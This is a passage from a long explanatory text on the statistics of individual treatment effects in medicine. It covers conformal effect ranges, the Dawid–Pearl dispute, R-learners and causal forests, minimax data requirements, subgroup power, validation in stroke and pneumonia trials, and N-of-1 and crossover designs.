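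For a patient in the study, we have to estimate only the outcome she would have had under the other treatment. Suppose her blood pressure fell by 12 mmHg on the drug, and the researchers calculate from the untreated patients that without it her blood pressure would have ended up somewhere between 4 mmHg higher and 6 mmHg lower. The drug therefore lowered her blood pressure by between 6 and 16 mmHg.

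A new patient has no observed outcome, so the simplest method calculates a 97.5 per cent range for each of her two possible outcomes, with the drug and without it. Suppose her blood pressure would fall by 4 to 20 mmHg with the drug, and could change by anything from a rise of 5 to a fall of 7 without it. The drug's effect, measured as the extra fall in blood pressure, would then be between 4 − 7 = −3 and 20 + 5 = 25 mmHg. Each outcome's range is wrong for at most 2.5 per cent of patients, so both are right for at least 95 per cent, however the outcomes pair up. The range for the effect is wide because the method makes no assumption about this pairing, and so has to allow for a patient who would have the best outcome with the drug and the worst without it.

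Lei and Candès also propose a way to get shorter ranges. They calculate effect ranges for half of the patients and train a model to predict those ranges from the patients' features. This version has no guarantee, and a further conformal step restores it but makes the ranges longer again. The version without a guarantee reached 95 per cent coverage in their simulations. But as Zhang and Richardson note, the simulations assumed that a patient's outcomes with and without the treatment were independent. The simulations therefore don't show how well the method works when patients who do well with the treatment tend to be those who would do badly without it.

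The simulations show the danger of reading a confidence interval for a conditional average treatment effect (CATE) as a range for one person's effect. Two popular methods for estimating CATEs, Causal Forest and X-learner, produced short intervals that were not meant to cover individual effects and missed far more than 5 per cent of them.

The guarantee holds only on average over patients, as it does for conformal ranges for outcomes. When the outcome is yes-or-no and there are no features, Zhang and Richardson's theorem applies to any method, including conformal ones. Recovery rates between 5 and 95 per cent therefore still give an interval that runs from harm to benefit.

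A range can be too wide to be useful even for a continuous outcome. Lei and Candès applied the version without a guarantee to data modelled on the National Study of Learning Mindsets, a large randomised trial of a behavioural intervention. They found ranges entirely above zero only when they allowed an error rate of more than 25 per cent.

### Whether a person has an individual effect

The table of four types assumes that every patient has two outcomes, one for each treatment, before anyone chooses between them. Dawid has argued against this assumption since 2000. Dawid and Senn say it makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine everything that will happen. Even then, it is hard to allow for events after treatment. We also never have enough information to predict both outcomes with certainty, and they consider it pointless to imagine what we would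 do if we had. They would use only the two recovery probabilities, which a trial can estimate, and choose the treatment with the higher probability.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) traces the dispute between Dawid and Pearl over whether each patient's outcomes are fixed. Pearl holds that they are, and that a trial's results appear random only because we don't know details such as each patient's physiology and history. Someone who knew all those details would know both outcomes. Beckers agrees with Dawid that we have no good reason to assume this is always true. He argues that even if the world is deterministic at the most detailed level, a less detailed description may have no deterministic version that uses only real properties.

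Other researchers use potential outcomes without assuming determinism. Robins and Greenland, replying to Dawid in 2000, described a model in which each person has a probability of each outcome under each treatment. In *Russian roulette* (2024), Gelman and Mikhaeil show how this differs from fixed outcomes, using the example of a player who has to spin the cylinder of a gun and fire it once. One gun has six chambers and the other has seven, and each gun holds one bullet. There are 42 equally likely combinations of results if the two guns are independent, which *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) points out is an assumption. The player survives with either gun in 30 combinations and dies with either in one. Switching from the six-chamber gun to the seven-chamber gun saves the player in six combinations and kills the player in five.

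Now suppose there are two antidotes to an otherwise fatal snakebite. The first fails for the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and the second fails for the seventh with an unrelated one. The proportions are the same as with the guns, so switching antidotes saves 6 patients in 42 and kills 5. But a genetic test could identify those five, whereas no test could identify the players whom the second gun would kill, because that depends only on the spin. Gelman and Mikhaeil therefore describe the effect on each player as a rise in the chance of survival, from 5/6 to 6/7. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

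The recovery rates of 49 and 21 per cent could arise in different ways. The treatment might raise every patient's chance of recovery from 21 to 49 per cent. Or it might be certain to help 49 patients in 100 and certain to make 21 worse off. Many treatments probably fall between these extremes. Gelman and Mikhaeil give the example of a headache drug that never works for migraines but has some chance of working for other headaches.

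Beckers proposes, as a compromise, that we treat the two potential outcomes as independent when we have listed every cause of the outcome, because any remaining variation must then be pure chance. Dawid once suggested a similar assumption. If the assumption held for Dawid and Senn's patients, the middle column of the earlier table would be correct, with 38.7 per cent helped and 10.7 per cent hurt. But it would hold only if no unrecorded fact about a patient affected recovery, which is hardly ever true in medicine. Beckers accepts that complete lists of causes are hard to find in practice, but gives systems we have built ourselves, such as computer programs, as an important exception.

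Ruth's outcomes with and without a statin are probably not already fixed, since whether she has a heart attack in the next ten years may depend on infections, stress and habits that are still to come. But even if we speak of her chances instead, a trial can't show how much a statin would change them. It might lower the risk from 8 to 6 per cent for every woman with her recorded features, or it might lower it to 2 per cent for half of them and raise it to 10 per cent for the other half. The average risk would fall to 6 per cent either way, so the trial results would be the same.

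## Estimating treatment effects for narrow groups

A trial can estimate the average effect of a statin in a group Ruth belongs to, but not what the statin would do to Ruth herself. If everyone in the group shares her recorded features, that average is the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). Narrowing the group makes the average more relevant to her but leaves fewer trial patients to estimate it from.

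### An average effect applied to one patient's risk

Doctors usually get round this by combining two numbers from different studies. A risk calculator gives the patient's risk without treatment, and trials give the treatment's average relative effect. This method applies the same relative effect to every patient, so the estimated benefit varies only with starting risk. If a drug has a relative risk of 0.75, treated patients have three-quarters as many heart attacks as untreated ones, so a 20 per cent risk falls by 5 percentage points and a 4 per cent risk by 1 point. Ruth's fall from 8 to 6 per cent follows the same rule.

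In *The Risk GP Model*, Fuller and Flores (2015) argue that medicine's standard way of making predictions has two steps, generalisation and particularisation (the "GP" of the title). A doctor first generalises a study's result to a target population, such as all women with a certain risk score, and then particularises it by treating the frequency in that population as a probability for one patient. In their example, a woman has a 25 per cent chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Trials with 90,056 participants found a relative risk of about 0.8 for statins, so the drug should lower her risk to 20 per cent.

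Generalising assumes that the people in the trials resemble the target population in everything that affects their response. Fuller and Flores doubt that this usually holds, because trials often exclude older people and people with several diseases, who are common in ordinary clinics. Particularising assumes that the patient is like a random draw from the target population. But doctors may be more likely to calculate a risk for someone who has had mild chest pain, and that person's risk is probably higher than the population's average.

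The method also assumes that the relative effect is the same at every level of risk, and whether that is true depends on how we measure the effect. Many trials report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event instead of its probability. At low risks the two measures give similar results. A relative risk or an odds ratio of 0.75 lowers a 4 per cent risk to about 3 per cent. But an odds ratio of 0.75 lowers an 80 per cent risk only to 75 per cent, while a relative risk of 0.75 lowers it to 60 per cent. At most one of the two measures can be constant across patients, and perhaps neither is.

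The cholesterol trials that Karungi and colleagues pooled suggest that the relative effect is not constant. The absolute benefit was about 0.36 percentage points a year where 1 per cent of untreated people had an event each year and 0.39 where 3 per cent did, although a constant relative effect would have tripled it. The trials also differed in other ways, so this is only a reason to be cautious about assuming a constant relative effect. According to *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects*, doctors often treat high-risk patients first without evidence that those patients benefit more.

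### Estimating the effect directly

We could instead estimate from trial data how the effect varies with patients' features. The simplest way is to fit one model to predict outcomes for treated patients and another for untreated patients, then subtract their predictions. But each model makes its own errors, which then look like differences in the effect. Kennedy, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax rates for heterogeneous causal effect estimation*, note that the effect can be much simpler than the outcomes. Blood pressure may depend in complicated ways on age, weight and kidney function, even if a drug lowers it by the same amount in everyone.

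The R-learner removes the complicated part first, adapting a method that the economist Peter Robinson published in 1988. In a trial of a blood pressure drug, it works as follows.

1. Split the patients at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, train a model to predict the fall in blood pressure from the features, ignoring who took the drug. Train another to predict each patient's probability of getting the drug. In a trial with two equal arms this probability is 0.5 for everybody, so the second model is unnecessary.
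3. For each patient in the second part, subtract the predicted fall from the actual one. Also subtract the probability of treatment from 1 if the patient took the drug, or from 0 if not. The results are the outcome residual and the treatment residual.
4. Find the effect function τ(x) that, multiplied by the treatment residual, comes closest to the outcome residual.

In symbols, the last step minimises the sum of [(Y − m(X)) − (A − e(X))τ(X)]² over the patients. Here Y is the outcome, A is the treatment (1 or 0), and m and e are the two models' predictions.

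Suppose four patients have the same features, and the model predicts a fall of 8 mmHg for all of them. The two who took the drug had falls of 12 and 10, and the two who did not each had a fall of 5. The outcome residuals are 4, 2, −3 and −3, and the treatment residuals are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The best value of τ is 6, which is also the difference between the treated average of 11 and the untreated average of 5. If the model had wrongly predicted 10, the outcome residuals would be 2, 0, −5 and −5, but the best τ would still be 6. The error in the outcome model cancels out because it changes the residuals of treated and untreated patients equally.

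Few real patients match exactly, so the method has to use data from similar ones. The analyst decides how by choosing a form for τ, such as a straight line or a flexible curve.

Causal forests derive the groups from the data. Each tree divides patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, selected to make the treatment effect differ between the resulting groups, and the forest averages many trees. In an "honest" forest, each tree uses some patients to select the questions and others to estimate the effects, so a chance difference in the first set doesn't also exaggerate the estimate.

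### How much data a narrow group needs

Kennedy and colleagues worked out the minimax rate for estimating these effects, which is how fast the worst-case error of the best possible method shrinks as the number of patients n grows. The rate depends on the number of features d and the smoothness γ of the effect, where a larger γ means that the effect changes more gradually as the features change. In favourable conditions, the error at one feature profile shrinks in proportion to n to the power −γ/(2γ + d).

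The formula comes from balancing two kinds of error. To estimate the effect at Ruth's profile, we average over patients whose features lie within a distance h of hers. Those patients are not quite like her, which causes an error of about h^γ. Their number is proportional to nh^d, so the error due to chance is about 1/√(nh^d). A larger h reduces the chance error but makes the patients less like her, and the best h makes the two errors equal.

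If γ is 2, halving the first error requires dividing h by √2, which shrinks the volume around Ruth's profile by a factor of 2^(d/2). Halving the chance error as well requires four times as many patients inside that smaller volume. The whole trial must therefore grow by a factor of 4 × 2^(d/2).

| What we want to estimate | Data needed to halve the error | Size of trial, starting from 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
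| Average effect | 4 times | 80,000 |
| Effect at a profile of 2 features | 8 times | 160,000 |
| Effect at a profile of 10 features | 128 times | 2.6 million |
| Effect at a profile of 20 features | 4,096 times | 82 million |

The rate would be no better even if researchers could see both potential outcomes for every patient. The difficulty comes from how narrow the group is, as it did when 20 yes-or-no features left most classes nearly empty.

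These figures describe a worst case in which we know only that the effect is smooth. If the effect depends on only one feature out of 20, or changes along a straight line, a method that assumes this can estimate it from far less data. The formula also leaves out how large the error is to begin with. If the effect hardly varies between patients, the average for a wide group is already close to Ruth's CATE.

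Records of ordinary care can be harder to learn from than a trial of the same size. For example, a drug that does nothing can look harmful if sicker patients get it more often. Suppose there are many small pockets of very similar patients. In half of the pockets the patients are sicker, and 60 per cent get the drug and 60 per cent die, whether or not they were treated. In the other half, both figures are 40 per cent. Overall, 52 per cent of treated patients die, compared with 48 per cent of untreated ones. Comparing patients within each pocket would reveal the mistake, but this is impossible in most pockets if most contain only one patient. Kennedy and colleagues base their proof on pairs of situations like this, one with a real effect and one without, that we can't distinguish using the data.

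Their slower rate applies when the probability of treatment and the outcome without treatment both change abruptly with the features. Let s be the average smoothness of these two functions. If s is below (d/4)/(1 + d/2γ), the error shrinks only as n to the power −1/(1 + d/2γ + d/4s). If γ is 2 and s is 0.5, halving the error takes about 360 times as much data with 10 features and 65,536 times as much with 20.

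Randomisation removes this penalty because the researchers set the probability of treatment. If half the patients in every pocket get the useless drug, 50 per cent die in each arm. Randomisation also lets us turn the task into ordinary prediction. In a trial with equal arms, we score each treated patient at twice their outcome and each untreated patient at minus twice their outcome. The expected score at any profile is then the CATE. For the four blood pressure patients, the scores are 24, 20, −10 and −10, which average 6. A method that predicts these scores can reach the faster rate, however abruptly the baseline outcome changes.

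Two papers from October 2026 extend these results. The original proof used an artificial population with gaps between clusters of patients. *Minimax rates for pointwise CATE estimation* (Hou and Li, 2026) shows that the slower rate also holds when patients are spread evenly over the possible profiles, and that an irregular spread can slow learning further. This further slowdown may be small. With 20 features, a treatment effect of smoothness 10, and the other two functions of smoothness 2, the paper's formula implies that halving the error takes about 25 times the data instead of 23.

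In *Global minimax rates for heterogeneous treatment effect estimation*, Liu and Neykov (2026) consider all profiles at once. The average squared error follows the same two regimes, with the same threshold. The error at the worst profile is larger only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. With 20,000 trial patients, 10 features and γ at 2, that factor is about 1.4, ignoring constants. So in principle, protecting the patient with the worst estimate is not much harder than being accurate for a patient chosen in advance.

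### Comparing two subgroups

Even comparing a treatment's effect in women with its effect in men takes a much larger trial than estimating the average effect. In a trial of N patients with two equal arms, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If half the patients are women, the standard error of the effect within each sex is √2 times as large. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is larger by another factor of √2, which makes it 4σ/√N, or twice that of the average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many patients as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many.

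Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg on average, and the standard deviation is 15 mmHg. A trial needs about 280 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. If the drug lowers blood pressure by 6.25 mmHg in women and 3.75 in men, the trial needs about 4,500 patients to have the same chance of detecting the difference between them. If one sex makes up only a tenth of the patients, it needs about 12,500.

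Most trials are only large enough to detect the average effect, so researchers who search them for subgroups will miss many real differences and find some false ones. Smit, Torres and colleagues (2026), in *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids*, describe a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries in which the benefit appeared to vary with the patient's month of birth (p < 0.001). They note that this result would have been hard to dismiss if the feature had been more plausible.

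In *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 reports on 162 trials. The analyses that directly modelled the treatment effect tested a median of 17 features. If none of 17 independent features changed the effect, testing each separately at the 5 per cent level would still give a 58 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

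### Checking a prediction that has no observed answer

We can test a risk model by waiting to see who has a heart attack. But if a model predicts that a statin will lower Ruth's risk by 2 percentage points, nothing we later observe about Ruth will show how much the statin changed her risk. Researchers can only compare groups again, preferably in a trial whose data weren't used to build the model.

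A common test is calibration for benefit. Researchers predict a benefit for each patient in a new trial, sort the patients by that prediction and divide them into, say, four equal groups. For each group, they calculate the observed benefit, which is the event rate among untreated patients minus the rate among treated patients, and plot it against the average predicted benefit. If the predictions are right, a line through the four points has a slope of 1. A slope of 0 means that patients with a larger predicted benefit did not benefit more.

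Each point on that line is a subgroup effect, so the test also needs large trials. *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* reports a slope of 0.64 in one independent sample, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.12 to 2.40. That interval is so wide that the model could be perfectly calibrated, be useless, or rank patients in the wrong order.

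A model that predicts the average benefit for everyone can also pass, so researchers want to know whether a model ranks patients correctly. One measure, the c-for-benefit, pairs each treated patient with an untreated patient who has a similar predicted benefit. A pair counts as a benefit if only the untreated patient had the event, and as a harm if only the treated patient did. The score is the share of comparisons between pairs in which the pair with the better observed result also had the larger predicted benefit. Guessing gives 0.5. Even a model that predicted every CATE exactly would usually score well below 1, because the two patients in a pair are different people and chance affects both outcomes.

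### Seventeen methods on two stroke trials

In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) tested 17 methods on two large randomised trials of aspirin given soon after a stroke. These were the International Stroke Trial, with 19,435 patients, and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial, with 21,106. They trained each method on two-thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest, and also trained on one trial and tested on the other.

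The table gives some results for death or dependency after six months in the International Stroke Trial. The fit score, a version of R-squared, is 1 for a perfect match between predicted and observed effects in groups of patients. It is 0 for a model that does no better than giving everyone the average effect, and negative for one that does worse. (An X-learner predicts each patient's missing outcome and then models the differences. The version here uses sums of many small decision trees.)

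| Method | c-for-benefit, training patients | c-for-benefit, new patients | Fit, training patients | Fit, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random forests for each arm | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
| Separate logistic regressions for each arm | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.685 | −1.701 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| X-learner with small trees | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |

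The separate random forests ranked their training patients almost perfectly but ranked new patients no better than chance. Of the 16 methods with a fit score for new patients, 14 did worse than assigning every patient the average effect. The X-learner's fit did not drop on new patients, but it ranked them only slightly better than chance. Results were no better when the methods were tested on the other trial. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was reliable.

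They also found that even simple methods predicted the outcome well. A hospital that judged these models by how accurately they predicted death or disability would not have known that the predicted treatment effects were wrong.

The trials don't show that the methods would fail everywhere. If aspirin's effect hardly varies with the features that the trials recorded, no method could have ranked the patients well. But the methods still predicted a benefit for some patients and no benefit or harm for others. The researchers also simulated 20,000 patients whose true effects they knew. Logistic regressions of the correct form recovered those effects, while the causal forest and the separate random forests did poorly. So data on 20,000 patients can be enough when the correct form of the regression is already known, but doctors rarely know it.

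### A pneumonia model that worked on new trials

Smit, Van Der Zee and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting benefit from adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids in community-acquired pneumonia*, had more success with a simpler model. Steroids can reduce the inflammation that makes pneumonia deadly, but trials had given conflicting results on whether they save lives. The researchers trained a regression on six trials, with a penalty that removes features unless they clearly improve the predictions. The model kept only one of 20 features, a blood marker of inflammation called C-reactive protein (CRP), and predicted a benefit for patients with CRP above 204 mg per litre.

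They published the model and their plan for testing it before they received the data from two further trials. This is how many of the 1,355 patients in those trials died within 30 days.

| | Died on placebo | Died on steroids | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP above 204 | 39 of 301 (13.0%) | 20 of 329 (6.1%) | 6.9 points |
| CRP of 204 or below | 49 of 370 (13.2%) | 46 of 355 (13.0%) | 0.3 points |

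Without steroids, the two groups had almost the same risk of dying. The Risk GP model would therefore have predicted the same benefit for both, about 3.5 points, which is half the benefit one group got and far more than the other got. Dividing patients by the severity of their pneumonia, as guidelines do, showed no significant difference in benefit. Distinguishing the two groups matters because steroids also roughly doubled the rates of high blood sugar and of return to hospital across the trials that recorded these harms.

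The p-value for the difference between the two CRP groups was 0.026, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Smit and colleagues list other reasons for caution in their 2026 review. An earlier analysis that pooled some of the same trials found no difference when it divided patients at a CRP of 188. REMAP-CAP, a large trial published in 2025, found no overall benefit from steroids in severe pneumonia and has not reported its results by CRP. Steroids may also harm patients with viral pneumonia, whatever their CRP, and a patient who arrives early may have a low CRP that is about to rise.

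The model succeeded without using narrow groups. It split patients at a single CRP threshold of 204, so each group contained hundreds of people in the new trials. The estimate for a patient with a CRP of 210 is still the average effect for everyone above 204, including people with twice that level. *Individualized treatment rule for early steroid use in hospitalized patients* describes a more ambitious attempt at a single hospital, using ordinary records instead of a randomised trial. The resulting rules for giving steroids were inconsistent across models.

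### What the PATH statement recommends

In 2020 an expert panel published advice on such analyses, the Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement. As Selby and colleagues summarise it, researchers should start with risk modelling whenever a trial finds an overall effect. They divide the patients by their predicted risk of the outcome, usually into quarters, and report the absolute and relative effects in each group. They should preferably use a risk model that other researchers have already validated.

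This keeps the useful part of the Risk GP model and tests its weakest assumption, that a treatment's relative effect is the same at every level of risk. The assumption roughly held in two trials of surgery for prostate cancer. For the quarter of current patients at lowest risk, that meant surgery reduced deaths from the cancer over 15 years by about 0.2 percentage points, which many men might not think worth an operation. The assumption failed for implanted defibrillators in heart failure, which mainly helped patients with a moderate risk of death. It also failed for high-dose heparin in patients with COVID-19, which helped the 60 per cent at lowest risk and seemed to harm the 30 per cent at highest risk.

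The panel was more cautious about effect modelling, which directly estimates how a treatment's effect varies with several features. It recommended this mainly for features that earlier evidence had linked to that effect. It also advised researchers to use methods that limit overfitting and, where possible, to test the model on independent data. It urged particular care when the trial found no overall effect.

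In their review, Selby and colleagues judged 20 of 23 claims from risk models credible, compared with 10 of 31 from effect models. Their criteria favour risk models, which use one score with good prior support, and David Kent co-wrote both the review and the PATH Statement. Nine of the ten credible effect models had passed a test on independent patients, which may be the more informative result. Researchers had tried such a test for only ten of the 41 effect analyses in the review. Seven reports used both approaches on the same trials, and effect modelling added something new in only one of them, an earlier version of the pneumonia study.

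### When two effect models disagree

Effect models can also give different results on the same data. Selby and colleagues describe two teams that applied causal forests to the same two trials of intensive blood pressure treatment. Only one team found that the effect varied between patients. In another report, the evidence for variation changed with the random number used to start the algorithm.

Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, treat such disagreements as a reference class problem and propose applying the reconciliation procedure of Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein to CATE models. They illustrate the problem with three scores for the risk of heart disease, which doctors could use to decide who should take aspirin. For at least 60 per cent of the people who might be given the drug, the advice depended on which score was used. But these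 scores estimate only risk, so reconciling them would not show whether aspirin works better for people at higher risk.

For real models of treatment effects, the procedure would use trial data to find the people about whom two models disagree, measure the average effect among them, and correct whichever model is further off. This works in principle, but each correction needs many more people than correcting a risk model does. Suppose one model predicts that a statin lowers a certain group's risk by 4 points, and another predicts 1 point. In a trial with 2,000 people from the group, 80 of the 1,000 without the drug have an event, compared with 60 of the 1,000 who take it. The estimated effect is 2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to 4.2, so either model could be right. With 20,000 people and the same rates, the interval would run from 1.3 to 2.7, and both models would need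 correcting. If the models had instead predicted untreated risks of 6.5 and 9.5 per cent, also 3 points apart, 2,000 untreated people with an event rate of 8 per cent would have been enough to show that both were wrong.

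## What repeated observation of the same person adds

In an ordinary trial, each patient takes one treatment and the researchers record one result. Doctors often call a patient who gets better on a drug a "responder", as if the result showed something permanent about the patient. The statistician Stephen Senn has argued for more than twenty years that one course of treatment can't show this. To find out whether the response is a lasting trait, researchers have to treat the same person again.

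### What one good result can mean

Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagines 1,000 patients with erectile dysfunction who each try a new drug once. It works for 700 of them. The drug might always work for 70 per cent of patients and never for the others, or it might work 70 per cent of the time for every patient. In the first case, a genetic test that identified the 700 would be very useful. In the second, no such test could exist, because the patients don't differ in how they respond.

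We could tell the two cases apart with a second attempt. In another of Senn's examples, 32 people with asthma try two inhaled drugs, and 24 of them can breathe out at least 200 ml more air in one second with the newer drug than with the older one. If all 32 repeat the comparison, we would expect these results.

| Patients with a difference of 200 ml or more | If response is a lasting trait | If it is chance each time |
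|---|---|---|
| Both times | 24 | 18 |
| First time only | 0 | 6 |
| Second time only | 0 | 6 |
| Neither time | 8 | 2 |

In both columns, 24 patients pass the threshold on each occasion, so one round of the experiment can't distinguish them.

The threshold can also misclassify patients. Suppose the newer drug is better by exactly 250 ml in every patient, and a patient's measurements vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 100 ml. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of √2 × 100 ml, or about 141 ml. Senn calculates that 36 per cent of patients would show a difference below 200 ml, so a doctor would call them non-responders even though the drug helps them as much as everyone else.

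The label can be unstable in real data. *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) describes a trial in which 71 patients took a low and a high dose of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 only to the high dose. The other eight responded only to the low dose, which makes little sense if response is a fixed trait, since more of a drug should not stop it working. There was still some consistency, because only about 13 patients would have responded to both doses if the two results had been unrelated. But some patients may have been less ill than others throughout, which would produce the same pattern even if the drug affected everyone equally.

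Comparing the share of responders in two groups doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half the patients on a placebo improve by at least 10 points on some scale, and improvements vary with a standard deviation of 10. A drug that gives every patient 2.5 extra points would raise the share to 60 per cent. Every patient benefits slightly, though doctors often read such a result as "one patient in ten benefits". *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* (2025), a paper on Alzheimer's trials, makes the same objection that a clinically trivial effect can push borderline patients over the threshold.

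### Designs that separate the sources of variation

Patients' results differ because some patients are healthier to begin with, some gain more from the drug, and everybody has good and bad days. Kinds of trial differ in which of these causes they can separate.

| Design | What each patient takes | What the design can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel trial | One treatment | Usual health, differences in effect, and day-to-day variation |
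| Single crossover | Both treatments, once each | Differences in effect and day-to-day variation |
| Repeated crossover | Both treatments, at least twice each | (It separates all three) |
| One N-of-1 trial | Both treatments, several times, in one patient | Whether this patient's effect is typical, since there are no others |

A single crossover compares each patient with themselves, which removes differences between patients in usual health. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) models each comparison between treatments as the sum of the average effect in the population, the patient's own lasting departure from that average, and a chance error. A second round helps separate the patient's departure from chance, because the average and the departure stay the same while the chance error is new.

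Let B be the variance of the lasting departures between people, and W the variance of the chance error in one comparison within a person. If B is 4 and W is 16, patients' first results have a variance of 20. A single crossover shows only this total. A repeated crossover also shows whether patients with an unusually large first difference tend to have a large second one. The covariance between the two rounds equals B, because the lasting departure is the only part they share, so the correlation here would be 4/20, or 0.2. If it were zero, there would be no lasting differences for a genetic test to predict.

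Researchers have tried to avoid the second round by adding groups of patients who take the same treatment twice. But *Submitted for Your Consideration* explains that this can't isolate differences in effect, because no patient takes both treatments more than once.

The more comparisons an N-of-1 trial includes, the closer its average gets to the treatment's effect on that patient. Araujo and colleagues note that a set of such trials following a common plan is also a repeated crossover trial, and can therefore estimate B.

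### How much weight a person's own results deserve

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg on average, but one patient's own trial shows a fall of 11 mmHg. We could use either figure or something in between. If we put a weight w on the patient's own average and 1 − w on the population's, the expected squared error is

w²W/n + (1 − w)²B,

where n is the number of comparisons the patient has completed. The first part is the chance error in the patient's own average. The second arises because the patient may differ from the population. The total is smallest when

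w = B/(B + W/n).

This is equivalent to the formula Araujo and colleagues derive. The table uses it with B = 4 and W = 16, on the assumption that the patient's own average stays at 11. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error, and for the population average alone it is 2 mmHg.

| Comparisons | Weight on own data | Best estimate (mmHg) | Typical error, own data alone | Typical error, combined |
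|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 7 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

After one comparison, the patient's own result is a worse guide to the treatment's effect on them than the average result from other patients. The two are equally good guides after four comparisons. Sixteen comparisons require 32 treatment periods, which would take almost five years if each lasted eight weeks.

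We therefore get the starting point from the population, and we estimate B and W from it too. If B is zero, the weight on a patient's own data stays at zero however long we observe them. The estimate of W matters even when we use only the patient's own average. Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, considers a patient with three comparisons. If we estimate W from those three alone, a 95 per cent interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average. If we estimate it from all 12 patients in the example, the interval extends 2.1.

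In the same simulated data, the formula pulls patients' estimates much closer together. Their own averages ranged from 50 to 348 ml of extra breath. B was only about 1,400 and W about 24,900, so a patient's average over three comparisons gets a weight of 0.14. The best estimates for the patients with the lowest and highest averages are about 174 and 216 ml.

*Evidence Based or Person-centred?* (Senn, 2018) reports an even starker result from a real trial, in which 26 healthy volunteers took a generic and a brand-name version of the epilepsy drug phenytoin and then repeated the comparison. After the first round, the generic seemed to reach the blood unusually well in some volunteers and badly in others. But for 18 of the 26, the group's first-round average predicted the second result better than the volunteer's own first result did. If there were no lasting differences between volunteers,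 we would expect the average to be the better predictor for about 17 of the 26, because a person's own result sometimes comes closer by luck. Senn accepts that this is an extreme case, since two versions of one drug probably have the same relative effect in everybody.

Someone running such a trial also has to decide when to stop. *Evaluating Personalized (N-of-1) Trials in Rare Diseases* models this decision with an experimental phase followed by treatment with whichever drug looks better. If two drugs are equally good on average and individual differences follow a bell curve, a patient who chooses on the evidence gets a share of the possible gain equal to the square root of w. With the numbers in the table, that share is 45 per cent after one comparison, 71 per cent after four and 89 per cent after sixteen. Each extra comparison also means another period on the worse drug, so it can be sensible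 to stop while the estimate is still rough.

### Blood pressure drugs and identical meals

How much people really differ in their response depends on the treatment, and few researchers have measured it. The best evidence on blood pressure comes from a Swedish trial. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* (Sundström, Lind and colleagues, 2018) describes the plan, in which each patient would take four common drugs one at a time, in random order, and then repeat two of them, without knowing which drug they were taking. The sequence would last about a year.

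*Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (2023) reports a trial that randomised 280 people with mildly raised blood pressure, 270 of whom completed a total of 1,468 treatment periods. People differed consistently in which drug worked best for them (P < 0.001). These differences appeared when either lisinopril or candesartan was compared with either hydrochlorothiazide or amlodipine. The researchers could rule out large differences of this kind between lisinopril and candesartan, and between hydrochlorothiazide and amlodipine. Lisinopril and candesartan act on the same hormone system, so it makes sense that someone who does well on one would do well on the other.

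The researchers estimated that personalised treatment could lower systolic pressure by a further 4.4 mmHg on average. This gain is only potential, because the trial did not test choosing drugs in this way. A doctor would first have to find each patient's best drug. When planning the trial, Sundström and colleagues assumed that a patient's readings on the same drug vary with a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, which makes W for one comparison 2 × 12², or 288. In one scenario they simulated, individual effects vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 mmHg, which makes B about 56. With these figures, a single comparison of two drugs would get a weight of only 0.16, and four comparisons would get 0.44. Giving one patient all four drugs four times each would take about two and a half years. Sundström and colleagues consider such N-of-1 trials far too long and hope instead to find blood markers that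 predict the best drug.

Blood sugar is much quicker to measure, and people now use wearable glucose monitors to get personal advice on what to eat. Such advice assumes that if a meal raises someone's blood sugar sharply once, it will do so again. In *Imprecision nutrition?* (2023), Hengist, Ong and colleagues tested this with 30 adults without diabetes who stayed in a research facility and ate the same meals about a week apart. They collected 1,056 meal responses across four types of diet, adding up the rise in blood sugar over the two hours after each meal. They describe the individual responses as unreliable. A person's response to a meal was a poor guide to their response to the same meal a week later, even though the controlled setting removed many of the differences between ordinary days.

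The measure may be part of the problem. According to *Interpreting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Through Metabolic Physiology* (2026), average blood sugar after a meal is fairly reproducible, while the summed rise that Hengist and colleagues used can vary more from day to day. Sleep, stress, exercise and earlier meals also affect the response. An app could reduce the noise by averaging over many repeats of the same meal, but a warning to avoid bananas based on a single breakfast would mostly reflect chance.

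### Statins, dummy pills and no pills

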